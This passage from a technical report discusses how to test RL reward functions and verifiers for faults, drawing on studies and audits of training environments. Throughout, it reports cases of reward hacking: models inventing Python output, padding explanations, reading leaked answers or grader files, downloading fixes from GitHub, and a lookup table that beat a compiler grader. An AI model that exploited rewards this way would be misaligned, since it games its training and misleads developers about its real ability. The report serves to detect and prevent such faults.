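J also doesn't measure how errors are spread within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and flipped some test results. In some runs they flipped results for individual responses or tests, and in others every result in a group at once.

Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, but flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run. Most of the individual-flip settings had only one or two runs, while the group-flip settings had more. In an expanded set of runs, Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of under 1 point with up to 20% of groups flipped and about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss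 of 2.9 points.

Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update still points the same way and is 80% as large as with correct rewards. Flipping rewards individually can also change which responses in a group are tied. Suppose all eight responses are wrong and each reward is either 0 or 1. Flipping the whole group gives every response a 1, so they remain tied and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping each reward with a probability of 10% gives at least one wrong response a reward of 1 57% of the time. If exactly one response gets it, its advantage is 2.65.

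An LLM judge that samples a new score for each response makes individual errors of this kind, so the group-flip results may not apply to a reward that has failed the determinism test.

It is also risky to conclude that a reward is sound because the model improved. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Testing a second family of models on new problems would reduce this risk.

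### Errors that a model can trigger

A reward that fails the duplication or padding test makes systematic errors, which the model can cause by changing what it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such errors with random ones. They had models work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They added one error at a time to a perfect verifier, trained two models against each version with DAPO, and measured the models' true accuracy on 500 new sums.

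| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

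Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so the reward for "python" made them much worse. They learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented number presented as its output, rather than simply inserting the word into a normal solution. When rewarded for "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Their accuracy rose at first but levelled off early, because once almost every response earns the full reward, there is little left to learn from. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

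The initial error rate is a poor guide to these outcomes. Few responses contained "python" at the start of training, so the verifier made few false positives then. Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first but led to worse training, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

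Two other quantities predicted the results better. One is how often the untrained model already produces the trigger. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here t is the trigger, S_t is the set of responses that contain it, and A* is the advantage under correct rewards. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

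Egashira and colleagues measured the frequency and conditional advantage of three-word phrases, then trained a model with a reward for each selected phrase. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of responses and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. Rewarding it produced a plateau at 0.68, because the model used the phrase while adding numbers correctly. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to copy the prompt's instructions repeatedly instead of answering, and the true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It faded during training, and the model reached 0.89.

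The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" received the false reward only 80% of the time, the Qwen model started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. The final outcomes also fit a comparison of the average reward from each strategy. A model that solves 85% of sums gets more reward by solving them than by using a trigger that works 80% of the time, but solving sums can't beat a trigger that always works. This comparison doesn't explain why the models avoided the 50% trigger early on, when they solved only about a fifth of the sums.

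A judge that rewards padding only half the time can still encourage it. The models had to choose between "Python" and correct answers, but a model can usually pad an answer and still get it right, so even an unreliable bonus for padding raises its expected reward.

### How easily could a model find padding or repetition?

Egashira and colleagues did not test open-ended rewards for padding or duplication, so we can only infer from their results what these faults would do in training. A model will probably find them, because any language model can add or repeat a sentence, and the edit works on almost every task. If the reward also grows with each addition, the model can discover the fault through small, accidental differences in length. A plateau or a bloated style seems more likely than a collapse if the padding doesn't interfere with the answer. A collapse becomes more plausible if the padding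 replaces the answer or uses up the space for it.

The closest experiment had more reassuring results. Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers if the response's length fell within a certain interval. In most runs this only delayed training, and fewer than 30% of wrong answers earned a false reward. The models exploited an interval more if it was wide or around 300, close to the length they settled on with a perfect verifier. But unlike a fixed interval, a reward that rises with every added sentence encourages longer responses whatever length the model starts from.

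A model's outputs can collapse into filler when the judge accepts filler in place of an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the judge tended to approve responses that began with a stock reasoning phrase. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports the company's experiments on how quickly a model finds a rare trigger. Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, about one story in 600, and was at 47.7% when training stopped after 100 steps.

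Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe goes further than the evidence. The words were harmless additions to a story, and the experiments used one very small model. Egashira and colleagues found that some rare triggers faded, and that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python". Still, the Llama model learned to write words it had rarely produced at first, which suggests that a developer can't dismiss a kind of padding just because it's absent from a few hundred sampled responses.

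In other runs, Prime Intellect combined the hidden reward, this time for the word "silver", with a visible reward for following writing rules. Only the visible part changed between these runs:

| Visible reward | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| Must pass every rule, which the model almost never did | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule, which the model always passed | 47 |
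| Average over all nine rules | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible reward was out of reach and slowest when the model could steadily improve on it. We would expect this from the tied-group calculation, because when every response gets a visible reward of 0, or every response gets 1, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, limited how much visible reward the model could earn and also made the hack more likely to spread. By the same reasoning, padding is most dangerous on questions that are much too hard or much too easy for the model.

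Before training, a developer could estimate the risk from stored responses by counting how many already contain filler or repetition and checking whether those are more or less accurate than other responses to the same prompt. These are Egashira and colleagues' two quantities applied to padding, but nobody appears to have tested whether they predict the effects of padding.

### Why some imperfect rewards did little harm

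Some systematic errors cause neither a plateau nor a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a preregistered comparison of two sets of tests for the same programming tasks, meaning that the researcher fixed the plan before seeing the results. The original tests accepted some wrong programs that the extended tests rejected. Training on the original tests produced a training reward 8.37 points higher than training on the extended tests, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The amount of false reward did not grow over 800 training steps.

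The likely explanation is that each fault was specific to one task. If the tests for a sorting function never try an empty list, a program that fails on empty lists is wrongly rewarded. That mistake doesn't increase the reward on a task about dates, whereas adding a padding sentence can increase it on both tasks.

Results with real LLM judges are mixed. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges, then had three frontier models score the results. Two inexpensive choices of judge averaged 1.0 and 2.7 points below the best judge in each setting, but the cheaper of the two was 6.2 points below it in one setting.

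How often a judge agreed with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well models trained with that judge performed. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had agreement scores of about 0.76, out of a maximum of 1. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, but Qwen3 8B got worse when it was trained on its own judgments of its responses. The study doesn't identify the errors responsible. It also can't rule out biases that the training judge shares with the frontier models. If both score padded responses too highly, a model that learned to pad would appear to have improved.

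In the earlier coding experiments, Plesner and colleagues could check for this because they could run the programs. They replaced the test results with a language model's predictions of whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the true score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did only one run with each judge.

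Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* for which they could calculate the right reward for every response. A program allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. A perfect reward gives credit for relevant features and deducts for irrelevant ones. An optimistic reward checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so citing irrelevant ones as well never lowers the reward.

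A 4-billion-parameter model started with a true score of 0.731. Training with the perfect reward raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training with the optimistic reward lowered it to 0.667 and 0.639, although the optimistic reward reached 0.940 in the first run. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. A different optimistic reward, which measured only how many of the relevant features the model cited, had a similar effect.

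The model padded its list of reasons while its responses got shorter, from about 65 words to 57 in the first run. A padding test that appends blank lines or stock phrases would miss this fault, and so would monitoring the length of responses during training. Adding irrelevant features to a stored explanation, as in the test for guessing, would reveal it.

Random errors also lowered the final score in this task when they were frequent. When Arunkumar and colleagues made the reward misread each feature with a probability of 5%, the score was 0.821, close to the clean runs. At 15%, the scores were 0.678 and 0.648, about as bad as with the optimistic reward. Each response has ten features, so a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of responses and isn't comparable with flipping 15% of groups. The model was not exploiting these errors, and its true score stayed above the score the noisy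 reward gave it.

Some inaccurate rewards did no clear harm. One used an outdated version of the program with a rule missing. It scored responses too low on average but usually ranked them correctly, and the model finished at 0.875 and 0.840. Training with an LLM judge that made few ranking errors ended at 0.865. This fits how GRPO works, because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any error that is the same for every response. But a padding bonus can rank a padded response above an equally good shorter one.

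In ten further runs with other models and settings, the optimistic reward always produced a lower true score than the perfect reward, and in seven of them the gap exceeded two standard errors. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not find out why it was smaller. All the models they trained had at most about 4 billion parameters.

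## What have such tests and audits found, and what do they miss?

The training experiments started from faults that the researchers had planted or already understood, but a developer with a new environment doesn't know which faults it has. Published audits give some idea of what to expect. The determinism, duplication and padding tests would have caught only a minority of the faults those audits found.

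### Verifiers with planted bugs

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote verifiers with deliberate bugs for arithmetic, JSON tool calls and short Python functions. The arithmetic verifier took the first number in the response as the answer. Ray then generated responses of known correctness and scored them. Over ten runs, the buggy verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic responses, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of the wrong responses, but Ray designed them with the same bugs in mind.

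Ray also added the missing checks one at a time to see which mattered. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the number of accepted wrong responses from 100 out of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictory answers rejected none of those 28, but tightening the numerical tolerance rejected them all. For code, judging what a function returns instead of what it prints cut the number of accepted wrong responses from 55 out of 100 to 26, and hidden tests rejected the rest.

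In another experiment, a search using only the rewards found an exploit of the tool-call verifier within two queries in 98 of 100 trials. Random picking would do about as well if 86.9% of the candidates are exploits, because two picks would then include at least one exploit 98% of the time.

The three property tests would miss most of these bugs, because the verifiers are deterministic and their errors have little to do with length or copying. A padding test might catch the arithmetic bug if it puts the padding first. Suppose the question is "What is 12 × 1?" and the response is "The answer is 13." The verifier reads 13 and gives no reward, and adding "You asked for 12 × 1." at the end doesn't change that. If the same sentence comes first, the verifier reads 12 and accepts the wrong answer.

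Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source validators. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face library that Xin audited, accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases, all of which had the right value in the prose but no marked final answer. Ray's contract requires the mark and Math-Verify's doesn't, so these are false positives only for a developer who needs the stricter rule. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero doesn't show whether it would reject a wrong call that it could parse.

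A small tool called *envfuzz* runs this kind of check before developers publish an environment. It runs three policies, one honest and correct, one honest but wrong, and one that does nothing, then tries attacks such as stopping early or stuffing the response with keywords. If an attack raises the reward enough, the tool blocks publication. Its precision and recall are perfect, but they were measured on only 12 synthetic environments that come with the tool. It is still in pre-release, and according to its documentation, finding no exploit does not prove an environment safe.

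### Faults in working environments

*Avalon-M1* describes a much larger audit, which its developers ran while training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they extracted a record of each training session, 10,000 to 100,000 per round. They searched the records for impossible events, such as two final results in one session, and for suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files. They also looked for many sessions with identical scores, and rebuilt the work of the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment to see what it did. The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

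| Fault | Environments fixed | Test that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can read the reference answer, rubric or names of hidden tests | 60 | A search for reference text in everything the model sees |
| The environment grades a repeated submission again | 48 | Repeating an action |
| Wrong references, grading errors or impossible tasks | 34 | Known correct responses |
| Agents interfere through shared files, counters or graders | 24 | Running episodes together |
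| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Known wrong responses |
| The reward grows with tool calls, or passive play scores as well as active play | 11 | Adding actions, or doing nothing |

The last column is inferred from the descriptions. An environment can appear in several rows, and the figure of 48 counts environments that installed a general fix, so some of them may never have rewarded the same work twice. The determinism test and the tests that repeat or add actions could have caught the faults in three of the six rows, but not the most common fault, leaked references.

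In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) report a similar exercise in one environment, where an agent runs a simulated clothing shop. They reviewed 756 trials and the code, and found seven exploits and two faults that penalised honest play. None of the nine involves random rewards or padded text, but stopping trajectories early would have exposed two of them. An agent that quit after 5 of 60 half-day periods got full marks for attendance, and quitting also cancelled its open orders without a fine. Trying another valid route would have exposed two more. Republishing a delisted product avoided the listing fee, and refunding a customer in instalments never counted as a refund, even when the customer got all the money back.

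Raghuvanshi and colleagues fixed each exploit, wrote a regression test for it, and added the exploit to a scripted policy that tries the whole catalogue. After the fixes, this policy scored 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest scripted policies that trade. The catalogue covers only exploits already found, so they also ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing on one task. The best scores were 0.21 and 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72.

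### A constant reward passes all three tests

A reward function that gives every response the same number passes all three tests, although the model can learn nothing from it. A reward function that gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one also passes, because copying or padding a response doesn't change whether its answer is right and so never raises the reward. Training on it would teach the model to give wrong answers. Youden's J is 0 for the constant reward and −1 for the reversed one.

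A suite therefore also needs responses whose quality the developer already knows. For the leaflet task, the good ones should name all five side effects in different ways: as a list, in everyday words, or in a single sentence. The bad ones could include an empty response, a copy of the whole leaflet, a list of twenty common side effects, and a statement that the medicine does not cause nausea.

These cases reveal a fault in the leaflet reward that no property test would find. The matching code gives 0.1 per matching sentence, so a response that correctly names all five side effects in one sentence gets only 0.1 from it. With 0.6 from the judge, the total is 0.4. A response that repeats two side effects until five sentences match gets 0.8. The developer should require every good response to score clearly higher than every bad one.

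The simplest bad responses can reveal the most. In one Avalon-M1 environment, the model had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

Testing with a constant response may not expose a faulty reward function. In another environment, the task was to write a program that separates valid from invalid cryptographic test cases, and the score was the product of the success rates on the two kinds. Always answering "valid" scores 1 × 0 = 0, but a coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The developers fixed faults of this kind by using Youden's J as the score, which gives both strategies zero.

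Property tests are still needed even when known responses are available. Cho and colleagues found that metamorphic tests of language models caught 11% of the failures that traditional tests with known answers missed. That share is modest, but metamorphic tests need no new labels.

### Leaked answers and wrong references

Leaked answers are hard to detect from rewards, because a response that copies the right answer appears to deserve a high score. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment for diagnosing faulty training runs on GPUs. An early version leaked answers through data attached to the prompt, and a simple keyword rule scored 1.000 before the repair and 0.296 after it. This example shows why the known-bad cases should include a policy that can't possibly solve the task.

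A more direct test is to replace the stored answer with a random string, run an episode that includes failed submissions and crashes, and search for the string in everything the model could read. This would find the most common leaks in the Avalon-M1 audit, which came through feedback, metadata and error messages. It wouldn't find answers in a repository's history or on the internet. After developers removed later commits from the history in one coding environment, an audit found that the model instead downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

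To detect a wrong reference, a test needs correct responses that don't come from that reference. If the leaflet's stored facts list "hair loss" where the leaflet lists "headache", a test that submits the stored facts will pass, but a response that someone wrote from the leaflet will lose 0.1. In coding tasks, the reference solution can also conflict with the task description. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found 15 patches (proposed code changes) that differed from the reference but followed the task description more closely than the reference did.

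### Tests that accept the wrong program

Rajan mainly tested how often coding tasks reward a wrong patch. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 a task description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it for a patch that would pass the tests without solving the problem. On 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the average over three runs was 57.8%, or 32.0% when the model couldn't see the reference patch. The rate therefore depends on the attacker's ability as well as on the tests.

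A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't always wrong. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when only differences on inputs that the task description mentions are counted. But some patches are clearly wrong, such as one that switched off the repair inside the two functions that tested it. An earlier version of Rajan's paper reported a rate of 28.6% instead of 22.4% because it counted three tasks on which the only "exploit" that passed was the reference fix itself.

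The same faults appear in data that developers have used for training. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests, from a set used to train an open coding agent. On inputs in the task description, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two further model reviews gave broadly similar results, but no person labelled these cases.

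None of the three property tests would catch a reward function that accepts wrong patches. A wrong patch gets the same verdict every time, with or without added comments. It helps to run the accepted program on new inputs and compare its outputs with those of the reference solution.

When there is no reference program to compare with, changing the task can serve the same purpose. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) call their version isomorphic perturbation testing in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the directions. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper rule is that trains with a red car go east. A verifier that checks only the directions will also accept "train 0 goes east", which restates the train's direction without explaining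 it.

Helff and colleagues score each response twice, the second time after renaming the trains and cars but keeping their colours and other features. A proper rule still works, but a list of named trains fails because names such as "train 0" no longer exist. A response that passes the first check but fails the second is a shortcut. This metamorphic test edits the task, whereas duplication and padding tests edit the response.

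GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR produced none. Those models differ in many other ways, so the stronger evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. The gap between the rewards on the original and renamed tasks grew during training with the ordinary verifier but stayed near zero with a verifier that used renamed tasks. All the tasks came from one benchmark, so it is unclear how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

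The method works only when the names don't affect the correct answer. If the question were "Which train goes east?", "train 0" would be correct and the renamed check would wrongly reject it. Renaming can also be too weak. In one Avalon-M1 environment, the model had to write a compiler, and the grader renamed variables and changed spacing in the test programs to catch memorised outputs. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler. Further changes, such as extra parentheses, made the table miss 98.6% of the programs. The developers consider generating new test programs the complete fix.

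Graders for science tasks, which often have numerical answers, can be too lenient in another way. Rajan took correct outputs from 40 such tasks and damaged them by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". The graders for five tasks wrongly accepted some of the 780 damaged outputs. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table, so it gave full reward even when every location in the answer was missing. Attacks by a language model had not exposed any of these five faults.

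### Planting defects to test the suite

A test suite may report no violations because the reward function is sound or because the tests cannot detect its faults. Mutation testing helps to tell these apart. The developer makes copies of the program, called mutants, and plants one defect in each. The tests kill a mutant if they fail on it but pass on the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

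One example is a repaired leaflet reward that credits each side effect once, with the judge's score held fixed. The known-good responses each state five side effects in five short sentences, and the known-bad ones are short and name none correctly. The table lists seven defects that the developer might plant in or around the matching code.

| Planted defect | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Loses a fact when two workers score at once | Determinism test under parallel load |
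| Counts matching sentences instead of side effects | Duplication test |
| Adds 0.1 to responses of more than 100 words | Padding test, if the padding takes a response past 100 words |
| Always returns 0.5 | Known-bad responses |
| Treats "does not cause nausea" as naming nausea | A known-bad response with that wording |
| Stores "hair loss" in place of "headache" | Known-good responses |
| Shows the model the stored facts in an error message | None of these tests |

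The property tests kill three of the seven mutants, and the known responses kill three others, for a combined score of 86%. The suite needs a leak test to catch the remaining mutant. The score depends on the choice of defects, so a developer who plants only counting errors could get 100% from a duplication test alone. *μPRL* (2024), a mutation-testing tool for reinforcement learning, addresses this by basing its planted defects on real faults from software repositories. Developers testing reward functions could base theirs on the published audits.

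Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, measured a suite of property-based tests in this way. For 75% of the programs, the suite killed 90% of the mutants. Generic tests, which a programmer can write once and apply to any problem in the paper's library, killed almost half of all mutants. The programs used older learning methods such as Q-learning and had no language-model judges, so the figures may not carry over. They still suggest that general tests are worth having and that catching a large share of defects takes tests specific to the task.

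If the reward is noisy, one failed test isn't enough to count a mutant as killed. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) considers two criteria for learning agents. One counts a mutant as killed if at least 80% of the ratios between its rewards and the original's are below 0.9, and the other uses a statistical test. For a reward function, the developer can run the test suite 20 times each on the mutant and the original. If the suite fails 16 times on the mutant and once on the original, the tests can distinguish them. If it fails 16 times on both, the failures come from noise.

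### Counting false alarms

Running the suite on a version without planted defects also shows how often it raises false alarms. Zero reports in 20 runs is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 14%, since a suite with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no reports (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). These runs measure only alarms due to noise, so someone also has to read a sample of the reported cases and record what share were real faults.

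Tests written by language models need careful checking. In Rajan's study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. A language model judged whether tests from several versions of the procedure blocked their exploits. Of its 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 were wrong. For one version, the model classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

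Rajan's own tools also had faults. One program skipped the parts of a patch it couldn't apply, then ran the tests anyway. Another read from a file that had since changed, so 19 of the 20 exploits it targeted differed from the ones Rajan had verified. Neither raised an error. A suite should therefore treat a skipped or crashed test as a failure.

The repairs can also cause false alarms. *Avalon-M1* counts 23 environments with fixes for problems that blocked honest work or hid results. Its developers advise testing any new block on recorded sessions and making it reversible.

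### Putting a suite together

It makes sense to start with tests that need no judge calls and whose failure would make later results meaningless. The counts below are for the repaired leaflet reward with its usual live judge, whose noise gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Step | What the developer does | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for leaks, and check that resetting and scoring leave the right state behind | 0 |
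| 2 | Run the known responses and all three property tests with the judge's score fixed | 0 |
| 3 | Score 40 known responses five times each with the live judge | 200 |
| 4 | Score 300 stored responses twice each | 600 |
| 5 | Apply eight duplication and padding edits to short, medium and long responses, 35 of each length per edit | 840 |
| 6 | Rescore the 20 pairs with the largest rises, ten times per version | 400 |
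| Total | | 2,040 |

Step 4 measures the judge's noise and supplies two scores for every original response, so step 5 needs calls only for the edited versions. The earlier formula for the number of pairs gives the figure of 35. Three lengths and eight edits make 24 tests, and the Bonferroni limit for each is 0.05/24, which raises $z_\alpha$ to 2.865. Suppose the developer wants to detect a gain of 0.05 with 80% power, and the true gain varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then

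$$n = \frac{(2.865 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0025/2)}{0.05^2} \approx 34.4$$

which rounds up to 35. This assumes a tolerance of zero. The developer should separate the lengths because a reward may favour padding only in short responses, as the reward for three lines of reasoning did.

At the prices that Plesner and colleagues estimated for grading HealthBench tasks, 2,040 judge calls would cost about 16 cents with GPT oss 20B and $272 with Claude Opus 4.6, though leaflet answers are probably cheaper to grade. One training pass over 1,000 leaflets with 64 responses each would need 64,000 calls, about 31 times as many. Many-turn environments cost more to test because the developer has to run the altered episodes again.

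Results that should block release outright include a leaked answer, a known-bad response that beats a known-good one, scoring that changes the state, and plain code that gives the same response two different rewards. A gain from duplication or padding should block release if every plausible value for it is above the tolerance. A noisy judge needn't block release, but the developer should set a limit on the noise before seeing the result.

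The rule for errors must differ between release and training. StoreBench gives a score of zero when files are missing or corrupt, which prevents a broken episode from counting as a success. But during training, a false zero teaches the model to avoid whatever it was doing. *Avalon-M1* warns that such zeros tend to coincide with particular behaviour and so bias learning. For example, if long episodes are more likely to crash the server, the model may learn to stop early. It is safer to retry or drop those episodes and count them separately.

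After release, the developer should rerun the tests that need no judge calls whenever the code changes, and the full suite whenever the judge model, judge prompt or rubric changes. StoreBench runs all its exploit tests on every code change and replays a recorded sequence of actions twice on every published version.

Another reason to rerun the tests is that training produces kinds of response that the stored set lacks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the reward goes up when a model exploits it, so the developer has to inspect the recorded behaviour separately. Such inspection revealed many of the faults in the Avalon-M1 audit, after code reviews had missed them.

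A smaller version of the suite can run during training. The training run has already scored each response once, so testing eight edits on 34 recent responses each, without grouping them by length, takes 272 new calls. How often to test depends on how fast the model changes. In Prime Intellect's experiments, one rewarded word spread to half the stories in 11 steps, so a test every 100 steps could come far too late. Testing every ten steps in a 1,000-step run would mean 100 tests, about five of which would contain a false alarm at the 5% level, so the developer should rescore the suspicious pairs before stopping a run. If the fault is real, the response that exposed it can be added to the known-bad set.
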